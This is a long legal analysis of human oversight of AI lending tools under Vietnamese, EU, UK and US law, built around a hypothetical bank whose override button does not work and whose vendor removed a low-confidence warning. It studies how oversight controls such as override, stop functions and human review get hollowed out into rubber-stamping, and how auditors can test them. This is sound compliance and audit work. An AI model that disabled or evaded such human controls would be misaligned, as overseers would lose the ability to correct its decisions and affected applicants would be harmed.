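*Giao dịch cá nhân từ 10 triệu đồng/lần do AI thực hiện* (Ánh Hồng, 2026) covered the circular on 16 November, just after it took effect. The circular could leave small borrowers in a weaker position. If an applicant wanted VND 30 million, the bank could argue that the tool was below the threshold and that the law prescribed no mechanism for the officer.

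These questions are practical because many Vietnamese banks have stepped up their use of AI in credit scoring and loan appraisal, according to VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking*. In *Ứng dụng AI trong cho vay cần quy định chuyên biệt* (2026), the lawyer Trần Minh Hải argues that AI raises new issues of decision-making authority and legal responsibility, so banks need more specific rules on how AI fits into the various stages of lending. Such rules could specify what an officer must be able to do before an approval counts as independent.

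### Systems that were already in use

Under Article 35, the provider and deployer of a system that was running before 1 March 2026 have 12 months to meet their "compliance obligations", or 18 months in health, education and finance. The system may keep running in the meantime, unless the authorities find a risk of serious damage and order a halt.

Decision 33 has its own compliance dates, which can oddly give an older tool a later deadline than a newer one. A bank whose loan tool was running before 15 August 2026 has until 1 September 2027 to comply. A bank that introduced the same tool a month later has only until 1 March 2027.

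These periods probably don't postpone the ban, because a bank needs time to redesign a screen or train its staff, but not to keep an override button that already works.

The wording of Article 21 supports this view. It allows the authorities to waive "compliance obligations" based on the results of a supervised trial, and it uses the same Vietnamese phrase, *nghĩa vụ tuân thủ*, as Article 35. If the phrase included the prohibitions in Article 7, the authorities could exempt a firm with good trial results from the ban on exploiting vulnerable children, which the legislators can hardly have intended. Article 35 also mentions only providers and deployers, so it gives individual managers and engineers no extra time.

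The transition might still delay the ban indirectly. If the ban protects only mechanisms that the law requires, and the bank does not have to provide one until September 2027, its lawyers can argue that there is no protected mechanism to obstruct before then. An investigator would have to rely instead on the general principle in Article 4(2).

The lawyers' argument is fairly strong if the button never worked, but much weaker if it worked in February 2026 and a manager disabled it in October, after the ban had taken effect.

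### Oversight rules in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats loan screening as a "high-impact" use of AI. Article 34 requires operators of high-impact systems to arrange human management and supervision. A Korean bank whose override button does not work may have failed in that duty, but the Act does not separately prohibit disabling the button. Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, in the version the Senate approved in December 2024, provides for human supervision of high-risk systems and gives affected people a right to human review.

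In China, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their rights and interests. This helps a loan applicant but not the loan officer. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms come closer to a ban on obstruction, because they require online services to offer users a convenient way to switch recommendations off. A service that hid the switch would break the rule. But the rule concerns what consumers see online, so a loan officer could not rely on it.

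Kazakhstan's AI law of November 2025 bans certain harmful uses of AI outright, including systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. A bank could disable an officer's override button without manipulating anyone, so the ban on manipulation would not necessarily apply.

None of these provisions bans obstructing human control as such, so outside Vietnam an investigator would normally have to rely on a duty of oversight or a right to review.

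### The bank's button, warning and brochure

If the bank operates in Vietnam and a manager switched off a working button, the act is clearly "disabling", and the dispute is over whether the law prescribes a mechanism for this tool. If the vendor never built a working button, the relevant provision is the provider's design duty in Article 14(1)(d), which applies only if the tool is high-risk.

The ban has no stated exception for justified limits. This could worry the second bank described earlier, whose system greys out the button when the applicant is related to the officer. The bank has a good answer, because the ban protects human control of the system without guaranteeing it to any particular employee, and a colleague can still decide the case. The bank's position would be weaker if the colleague never answered.

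Article 7(5) covers the erasure of mandatory warnings only, so it applies to the removed warning only if that warning was mandatory. Article 14 requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to give users and affected people risk warnings, together with public information about how the system works. The vendor could argue that this requires a general notice about the tool's limits, not a flag on an individual doubtful file.

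Article 7(4) may better fit the removal of the low-confidence warning, because it protects supervision as well as intervention. Officers cannot supervise the tool well if they cannot tell a doubtful score from a sound one. The investigator would need evidence that the warning was part of the supervision mechanism, which the vendor's own risk documents may contain. If those documents list the warning as a safeguard, the vendor will struggle to explain why an update removed it.

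The brochure's promise that "humans stay in control" does not disable or distort any mechanism, and a sales brochure is not mandatory information. But if the tool is high-risk, the vendor must describe to users how it works, and the bank must account to the authorities for how it operates the tool and controls the risks. A vendor that included the promise in that description, or a bank that repeated it to an inspector while the button did not work, could be falsifying or concealing legally required information.

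## Checking an overseer's controls under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is the main EU rule, since the EU has no general ban like Vietnam's. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An auditor therefore starts by checking what the loan officer can do at the screen, then traces any problem back to the vendor or the bank.

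In Vietnam, the bank could argue that its officers' approval kept the tool off the high-risk list, but that argument is unlikely to succeed in the EU. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it does not change a system's purpose or area of use. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

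### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Type of system | When the oversight duties apply |
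|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, if it is a safety component or the product itself and the product needs a third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
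| High-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| High-risk systems already on the market before their date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rule for older systems may matter more to the bank than the date in December 2027. Its tool is already on the market, so Article 14 will not apply to it unless the design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the vendor first lawfully sold that type and model, regardless of when a particular bank buys its copy. The vendor could still be selling the same screen, with the same nonworking button, to new customers in 2029.

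The Omnibus does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether repairing the button would count as one. If it did, a vendor that fixed the button would take on all the high-risk duties, and might prefer to leave it broken. A repair that restores a function of the original design probably should not count. Adding an override to a tool that never had one is harder to describe as a repair.

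Removing the low-confidence warning could also be a significant change, since it leaves officers with less information for judging a score. An auditor needs the dated release history, because an update that would have no legal effect in November 2027 could end the exemption if released a month later.

### What the vendor has to build and explain

Under Article 14, the vendor can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

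The vendor might use this choice to defend a button that doesn't work. Its manual could tell officers who disagree with a refusal to phone a back office, where staff would issue the loan by hand. Article 14 does not expressly rule this out. But the vendor must supply the system so that overseers can override its output, and a phone number does little to meet that requirement when a working button is clearly feasible. The phone line would be easier to defend as a backup for when the screen is down.

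The measures must also address misuse that the vendor could reasonably foresee, such as officers with a backlog pressing "Confirm" without reading the file. A vendor could not avoid this duty by moving abroad, because the Act binds all providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

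The vendor must supply instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* lists their contents. The instructions must cover the oversight measures, the accuracy the bank can expect and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where relevant, they must also explain how to interpret the outputs and the logs.

The instructions have to be correct as well as complete. A quick check is to sit at the screen and follow the manual's instructions for changing a decision. If the manual explains how to use "Change decision" and the button does nothing, the vendor has a problem under Article 13 as well as Article 14. Boeing's manual for Lion Air similarly described a sensor alert that did not work. If the manual instead states that officers can only confirm decisions, the vendor has documented its own failure to provide an override.

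Auditors can find practical detail in a non-binding guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), which the agency plans to update for the Omnibus. One of its worked examples, a system that proposes amounts of financial aid for families, is similar to the loan tool. AESIA expects deployers to run acceptance tests before they use a system, so the bank's testers should have noticed the button.

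### Five abilities at the loan officer's screen

Under Article 14(4), the vendor must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output, and stop the system.

An auditor can check the officers' understanding by asking them which applicants the tool tends to get wrong. If the vendor knows the tool misreads self-employed people's incomes and no officer has heard of the problem, the vendor has not told the officers what they need to know. The auditor also checks whether the screen shows the income figure the tool used, preferably beside the tax return it came from, so that an officer can spot a misreading.

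Monitoring also means noticing faults that cannot be seen in any single file. In AESIA's aid example, officials receive plain-language information about how accurate the predictions are and how evenly the system treats similar families. A loan officer might need to know that refusals of self-employed applicants doubled after the last update. The bank's screen does not support this monitoring because the vendor removed the low-confidence warning without replacing it.

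To keep people alert to automation bias, AESIA recommends training and a "forced error" mode, which presents deliberate errors so that the deployer can study how people respond. The mode should run only in a test environment, because in live use it could cause a real error. In the aid example, the official has to notice the wrong amount, mark it as an error and enter the right one. An officer at the bank could not complete this exercise, because the screen offers no way to enter a different decision.

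The screen layout also encourages officers to agree with the tool if "Confirm" is already selected when the file opens, or if the tool's proposal appears before the application. A signed training form on automation bias is weak evidence that officers can resist that influence.

Officers may misinterpret a score with confidence, which makes the error easy to miss. For example, a score of 0.62 might mean that the tool ranked the applicant above 62 per cent of past applicants. One officer may read it as a 62 per cent chance that the applicant will repay, and another as a 62 per cent chance of default. An auditor can discover such errors by asking several officers separately to explain the same score.

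AESIA also suggests counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the system to reach a different result. For example, the screen might state that the tool would have proposed "grant" if the applicant earned €300 more a month. An officer who knows that the applicant does earn that much would then find the error. If the screen showed only the word "refuse", the officer would have almost nothing to interpret.

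The bank's screen fails most plainly on override. Overseers must be able, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has a separate clause for each of the last three. The bank's officer cannot disregard the loan tool's proposal by deciding a file without regard to it, override it by changing "refuse" to "grant" before the letter goes out, or reverse a refusal that the applicant has already received.

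If the button responds, the auditor should change a test file from refusal to approval and check that the bank's other systems act on the change. The letter should offer the loan, and the payment system should release the money. The auditor should check the file again the next day, because an overnight scoring run might restore the refusal. AESIA wants the system to record both the action it proposed and the one the person took. If the log contains only the final decision, nobody can calculate an override rate from it.

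The words "in any particular situation" allow limits on an individual officer's power to override. A bank could let officers override the tool only on loans below €5,000, provided a colleague with a working control decides the rest. If nobody can change a refusal above that amount, the overseers lack the required ability in the cases where an error harms the applicant most.

AESIA recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect. In the guideline's example, an official studies each request and sets the final amount. The bank will point out that its loan officers also validate each file, but they cannot set anything themselves.

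### Stopping the loan tool and stopping a machine

An override corrects one case. If the tool starts refusing everyone from a particular town, someone has to stop the whole system. Article 14 requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

The EU's rule for machinery is stricter than the AI Act's and much older. The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see, recognise and reach quickly. The stop must be available in every operating mode and end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. The stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces the Directive, keeps these requirements.

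Article 14 does not mention visibility, operating modes or restarting, but the machinery rules suggest useful questions about the loan tool. Can the responsible person find the control without the manual? Does the control also stop applications that the bank processes in bulk? Does the tool stay off, or does a scheduled job restart it?

Boeing's MCAS could start again after pilots used the trim switch, which shows why it matters whether a system can restart after a person intervenes. The machinery rules do not cover aircraft, but they would prohibit an emergency stop that let a factory press restart in this way.

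A safe state is harder to define for a loan tool than for a press. Switching the loan tool off hurts nobody physically, but it could leave hundreds of applicants waiting or trigger a rule that rejects any file without a decision after 10 days. AESIA calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan that restores the process it supported. At the bank, "Stop" should immediately prevent the server from sending refusal letters, not just freeze the officer's screen, and unfinished files should go to staff who can decide them by hand.

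It may be enough for an officer in one branch to be able to pause a queue and call a named manager who can stop the whole tool. The officer does not need the power to halt lending across the country. The auditor should make that call without warning and time it.

Under the Omnibus, Article 14 will not apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Machinery Regulation will then cover both the emergency stop and the AI oversight of a factory robot with an AI safety function.

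### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires the two-person check described earlier for remote biometric identification, which typically identifies people at a distance. The loan tool does not do this, and a face scan that only confirms a customer's claimed identity does not count. The rule would matter if the bank's branches used cameras to look for people on a fraud list.

Before the bank acted on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority would have to verify it separately. Under Recital 73, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this should not become a burden. The two people may work for different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks.

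Two names in a log do not prove that two people checked the result separately, though. An auditor should find out whether the second person sees the first person's answer before giving their own, and whether someone could enter both answers from one account. If the entries are routinely two seconds apart, the second person is probably approving without checking. According to DIN's table of contents, the draft standard has clauses on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and on keeping reviewers independent.

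The exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum applies only where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate. A police force cannot decide this for itself, so the auditor should ask which legal provision the force relies on. The rest of Article 14 still applies, including the requirement that the overseer be able to disregard a match.

### The people the bank assigns

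The vendor supplies a system that people can oversee, and the bank has to assign people to oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that, in practice, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

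The officers' work provides better evidence, since a competent officer can judge a self-employed applicant's accounts without the tool's help. AESIA recommends testing whether people have absorbed their training and paying special attention to new versions of the system. The bank should therefore be able to show what it taught officers when the warning disappeared.

Giving overseers the authority to override decisions in a job description is not enough if managers discourage them from using it, as happened to employment advisers in Poland. An auditor can ask to see the last 10 overrides and speak to the officers who made them. If there are none, the auditor should ask officers what they think would happen to them if they overrode a decision.

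The Act does not define "support", but an officer who has four minutes per file and needs 15 to complete the override procedure clearly lacks it. The bank may organise its own resources as it chooses, so it can hire more officers, send each officer fewer files or shorten the procedure.

The Omnibus softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. The July 2026 text of Article 26, in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires trained overseers, so a bank can't rely on this change to stop training its loan officers.

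Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates. A bank meets this duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law, but this concession does not cover the choice of overseers.

It is less clear whether the concession covers another duty. A deployer must suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that following the instructions could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank could argue that the concession covers this duty because it is in the same paragraph as the monitoring duty, but the concession mentions only monitoring.

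A manager who switches off a working override creates a bigger problem for the bank. The bank is no longer using the tool according to the instructions, and its officers can no longer exercise their authority. The bank may also become the tool's provider under Article 25, which applies when a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system. Substantial modifications include unplanned changes that affect compliance with requirements such as human oversight. The bank could reply that the vendor supplied the off switch as an ordinary setting. The vendor would then have to explain why it let customers disable a safeguard that the law requires.

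### "As appropriate and proportionate"

How much of this the Act requires depends on the phrase that introduces the five abilities. Some flexibility makes sense, since nobody could review each activation of an emergency brake before it happens. A vendor should not have to install a control that would be useless or dangerous.

The vendor is the first to judge which controls are appropriate, but it saves money by leaving them out. It could claim that overrides make lending less consistent, or that a stop function is disproportionate for a tool that doesn't operate machinery.

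Two other parts of Article 14 limit this freedom. The basic duty of effective oversight has no such qualifier, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The most sensible interpretation is that vendors may vary the means of oversight, or even omit an ability that makes no sense for a particular system, as long as people can still oversee it effectively. AESIA considers that the abilities to override and to interrupt a system "absolutely determine the level of human oversight", so omitting either needs an especially good reason.

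The vendor of the loan tool would struggle to find one. Consumer loans do not require decisions within seconds, wrong refusals harm people, and an officer already opens every file. The vendor could more easily rely on the phrase to settle details, such as whether each officer needs a stop button or whether a large loan needs a second signature.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, but does not specify how to prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty will be hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers neglects causes in the design and the work setting. They question whether the Act should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk itself.

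The legislators had some justification for not prescribing a remedy, since even a sensible-sounding remedy can backfire, as simple explanations did in the antidepressant experiment. A law requiring such explanations could have made the problem worse, and the law would have been slow to correct. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves want technical standards to refer to current research.

A banner reading "Beware of automation bias" might satisfy the awareness provision on a literal reading, but it would not meet the duty of effective oversight if officers kept confirming obvious errors. An auditor should therefore treat proof of awareness as a minimum and base the assessment on how officers perform.

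Technical standards could make both provisions more precise, but auditors need to check that they have the right document. AESIA refers to a draft called prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight. In February, VDE, a German technical association, also expected that standard to turn the oversight duties into engineering measures (*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems*, 2026). By May, the draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), mentioned only logging in its title. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) links this draft to Article 12, the Act's rule on record-keeping. A vendor that cites conformity with prEN 18229-1 as proof of human oversight is therefore providing evidence about its logging rather than its oversight.

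Part 3 of the standard, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. DIN published it as a draft on 7 August 2026, with public comments open until 7 October. It has clauses on reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where people cannot intervene in real time, all of which Article 14 leaves open. Once the EU lists a final standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system that meets it complies with the requirements it covers. A vendor gets no such presumption from meeting a draft, but an auditor can still use the draft as a guide to good practice.

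### Whether a hidden override is banned manipulation

The exemption for older systems does not cover Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques and carries heavier fines than Article 14, so a lawyer has good reason to try it against the bank's existing tool. However, Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that every element of the ban must be met for there to be a breach.

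Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The vendor and the bank both do.

The system must also deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The grey button probably doesn't meet this condition, because it is disabled and looks disabled. The lawyer would have a better case if the screen showed a file as locked when officers could still change it. An override placed four levels down in a settings menu is harder to judge, since the cause may be poor design. A design note about "reducing overrides" would help to show that it was hidden on purpose.

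When the vendor sells the model and the screen as one product, it is not very convincing to argue that the menu is ordinary software and that the AI deploys no technique.

According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the text, the technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The grey button fails this condition too, because an officer who sees that a refusal is wrong but cannot change it lacks power and is not misinformed. An officer who doesn't know that an override exists is in a different position, because they confirm the refusal believing they have no alternative. The missing warning also leaves officers less informed, but an omission alone is hard to describe as a technique.

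Whether the officer is an employee should not matter, because the ban protects a "person". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban aims to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

The lawyer must next prove that the officer took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Records from before and after the vendor moved the override could help. If officers changed 2 per cent of refusals in the spring and none after the update, and the tool's accuracy stayed the same, the new menu is the likely cause.

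A button that displays "Decision changed" and then discards the change is plainly deceptive, but the officer made the right decision and the system ignored it. The lawyer would therefore have to argue that the deception caused a later decision, such as closing the file when the officer would otherwise have alerted a manager.

Finally, the practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The harm may fall on someone other than the person deceived, so the applicant's loss counts. A wrongly refused €800 loan is probably not significant harm if another lender will grant it the next day. The case would be stronger if the applicant lost a home because of the refusal, or if the hidden control led to thousands of wrong refusals.

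The brochure does not help the lawyer, because the ban covers only techniques that the AI system deploys. The brochure's promise that "humans stay in control" may deceive the bank into buying the tool, but it comes from the vendor's sales staff.

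## Judging whether human review of a decision is real

An applicant whom a bank refuses a loan never sees the loan officer's screen, so rules about its override buttons help the applicant only indirectly. The applicant needs a right to have a person reconsider the case. In the EU this right comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The bank will answer that a loan officer confirmed the refusal, and the dispute will then be about whether the officer had any real part in the decision.

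### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 of the GDPR applies if an organisation makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this rule as a prohibition in principle. The bank can therefore breach it even if no applicant objects.

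Human involvement before a decision has a different legal effect from involvement after it. If an officer plays a real part before the letter goes out, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does, the bank needs one of the three grounds. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the applicant obtain human intervention afterwards. A good complaints desk meets that duty, but the original decision was still solely automated, so a bank with no valid ground has broken the rule even if the desk corrects every mistake.

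Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token gesture does not count as real human involvement in a decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The bank cannot pass this duty to its vendor, because Article 22 binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) points out that a supplier's compliance documents are evidence about the tool and do not show that anyone at the bank looked at an output before it affected a customer.

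### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, makes it much harder for the bank to argue that its software only produces a score and a proposal, and so decides nothing. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached her score, the agency described its method only in outline and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

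The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Michalsons reports the wording. A poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that a narrower reading would create a gap in legal protection. Under that reading, SCHUFA could have said that it only prepared the decision, and the lender could have said that its own staff made it. The lender usually could not have explained the score anyway.

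The ruling therefore does not depend on who nominally made the decision. How far this reasoning extends is uncertain. An academic comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counted as a decision because of the German court's factual finding about how lenders used it. Another lender might use the same score as one consideration among several.

Suppose a bank's officers study every file, have a working override button and still agree with the tool 98 per cent of the time, because the tool is good. On a broad reading of SCHUFA, the bank draws strongly on the score, so Article 22 applies. On a narrower reading, the ruling closes a gap that arises when one company produces the score and another makes the decision, and there is no such gap when one bank does both. The narrower reading fits the Court's reasoning better, since officers who properly examine each file are doing what Article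 22 requires. But the Court's test refers to the weight of the score and does not mention the quality of the review, so a cautious bank would not rely on the narrower reading.

The applicant at the bank with the disabled button hardly needs the SCHUFA ruling to show that the tool alone made the decision, because the officer could not have approved the loan. The ruling would matter more if the vendor calculated the scores on its own servers and sold them to many banks, because the vendor itself might then be making Article 22 decisions.

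The Court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists a later Austrian decision, from September 2025, that found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

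### Uber and Ola

The human in SCHUFA worked for another company, while those in the Amsterdam cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola worked for the companies being sued.

Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and maintained that members of a specialist risk team had examined the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, or that their part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case, the appeal court applied Article 22 to Ola's automatically generated fraud scores and earnings profiles.

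In the appeal, Uber could point to reviewers but could not show what they had contributed. A bank that produces only a list of officers' names and the times they pressed "Confirm" would have the same problem of proof.

In a further decision on 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and had temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected possible fraud or ratings that were too low. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The French data protection authority, CNIL, worked with the AP on the case, which began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete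 absence of human intervention".

In 2021, the district court considered a temporary automatic block too minor to affect a driver significantly. The AP took a stricter view, giving more weight to the fact that drivers cannot earn money through Uber while their accounts are blocked. A bank could face a similar argument if its tool automatically freezes an application for three weeks while the applicant is trying to buy a car for work.

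Uber rejects the decision and considers the fine disproportionate. According to Hennis, the company says that its staff now take part in such decisions and that a blocked driver can contest the outcome. The European Data Protection Board confirmed in October, in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, that Uber had appealed and that there was no final judgment.

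Because the AP found no human involvement at all, the fine gives little indication of how much is enough. The AP's draft guidance of March 2025 is more useful. PPC Land reports that in it the AP expects reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case warrants it. The loan officer does not have that authority.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

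In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI Omnibus, which has already become law. The proposal would turn the individual's right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It also states that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision.

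Under the contract ground, an applicant can currently argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" because the bank employs loan officers who could have decided the case. That argument would fail under the proposal. The applicant would still have the right to human intervention afterwards, because the Commission did not change the paragraph that grants it.

The change may not survive. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped it. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position. Four days later, Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament did not yet have a position. Both institutions have to agree before the law changes,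 so banks must still follow the existing Article 22.

### Quasi-automation

Article 22 gives organisations a reason to put a person in the process, however little that person does. In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called the result "quasi-automation". SmarterArticles quotes his definition, in which humans serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated system. He warned that rules written for purely automated decisions do not apply once a human rubber-stamps the result. His case studies included content moderation on social media and border searches based on airline passenger data.

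The bank's process fits this description because the officer's click changes nothing, yet it could take away the applicant's right to an explanation and to human intervention.

Courts and regulators can refuse to treat a mere click as human review, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did. That protects applicants who can afford a dispute and obtain the evidence, but many people would not get that far. PPC Land reports an AP survey in which almost 40 per cent of people living in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for human intervention.

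Newer laws address quasi-automation more directly. Some specify what a person must do for their involvement to count. Others apply whenever a system influences the decision, so adding a human does not remove the law's duties.

| Law | When its protection applies | What it requires of the human |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no "meaningful human involvement" | No fixed list, but the extent of profiling is relevant |
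| EU Platform Work Directive | A system takes or supports decisions that significantly affect platform workers | Competence, training and authority to override; protection against punishment for using it |
| California's privacy regulations | Technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it and other relevant information, and authority to change the decision |
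| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | A system's output materially influences a consequential decision | Authority, training, primary evidence, information about the system, and no defaulting to its output |

### The UK, platform work and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 in British law, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now make most significant decisions by automated means alone, although the Act sets stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. If it does, it must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

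A British bank therefore has less need to pretend that its officers make the decisions, because it can admit that the tool makes them if it offers the safeguards. Pretending would still save it the cost of those safeguards, so the definition of meaningful involvement matters. Under the Act, anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The loan tool's proposals rest almost entirely on profiling, so the officer would have to contribute something substantial for their involvement to count. The government can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count, which could make the law clearer or let a minister approve a weak form of review.

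EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. It requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their systems, and a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. The Directive does not define what counts as a human decision, so a platform could try to comply by having someone click to approve the system's decision. However, a purely formal reviewer is harder to defend under the oversight rules, because the people overseeing the system must be able to override it.

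It bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining overseers for doing their job, a protection that most of the other rules lack. A formal power to override is of little use to overseers whose manager forbids them to use it, as happened in Poland's employment service, or who expect to lose a promotion for using it.

California's Privacy Protection Agency has adopted regulations that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027 when they use automated technology for significant decisions, including lending. A business has substantially replaced human decision-making if it uses the technology's output without human involvement, which the regulations define by the three requirements in the table. An officer who understands the score and has full authority still does not meet these requirements if they look only at the score.

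The test may not apply to the loan tool, though it would suit it well, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes most of the information a bank holds on consumer loan applicants. A Californian applicant would therefore need to check the exemption before basing a case on the three requirements.

### Colorado's right to a human review

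Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal an adverse decision to a human if technically feasible, but the Act will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

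The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, keeps a right to review in a different form. After an adverse outcome, a consumer can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law covers lending. It includes systems that only score or recommend, as long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so a bank cannot avoid the law by having an officer confirm each refusal.

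The deployer must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained and must consider the relevant primary evidence available. For a self-employed applicant, this would mean opening the tax return as well as reading the income figure the tool extracted from it. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its main limitations, the types of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

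Finally, the reviewer must not "default to the system output". Because this requirement concerns conduct, a job description cannot prove that it is met. An investigator would have to look at what reviewers did when the primary evidence contradicted the tool.

The vendor must also give the bank instructions for meaningful human review, where such review applies, and report changes to the system's risk mitigation within a reasonable time. The missing low-confidence warning could fall under the reporting duty. If the warning was there to reduce the risk of wrong refusals, the vendor should have told the bank that the update would remove it.

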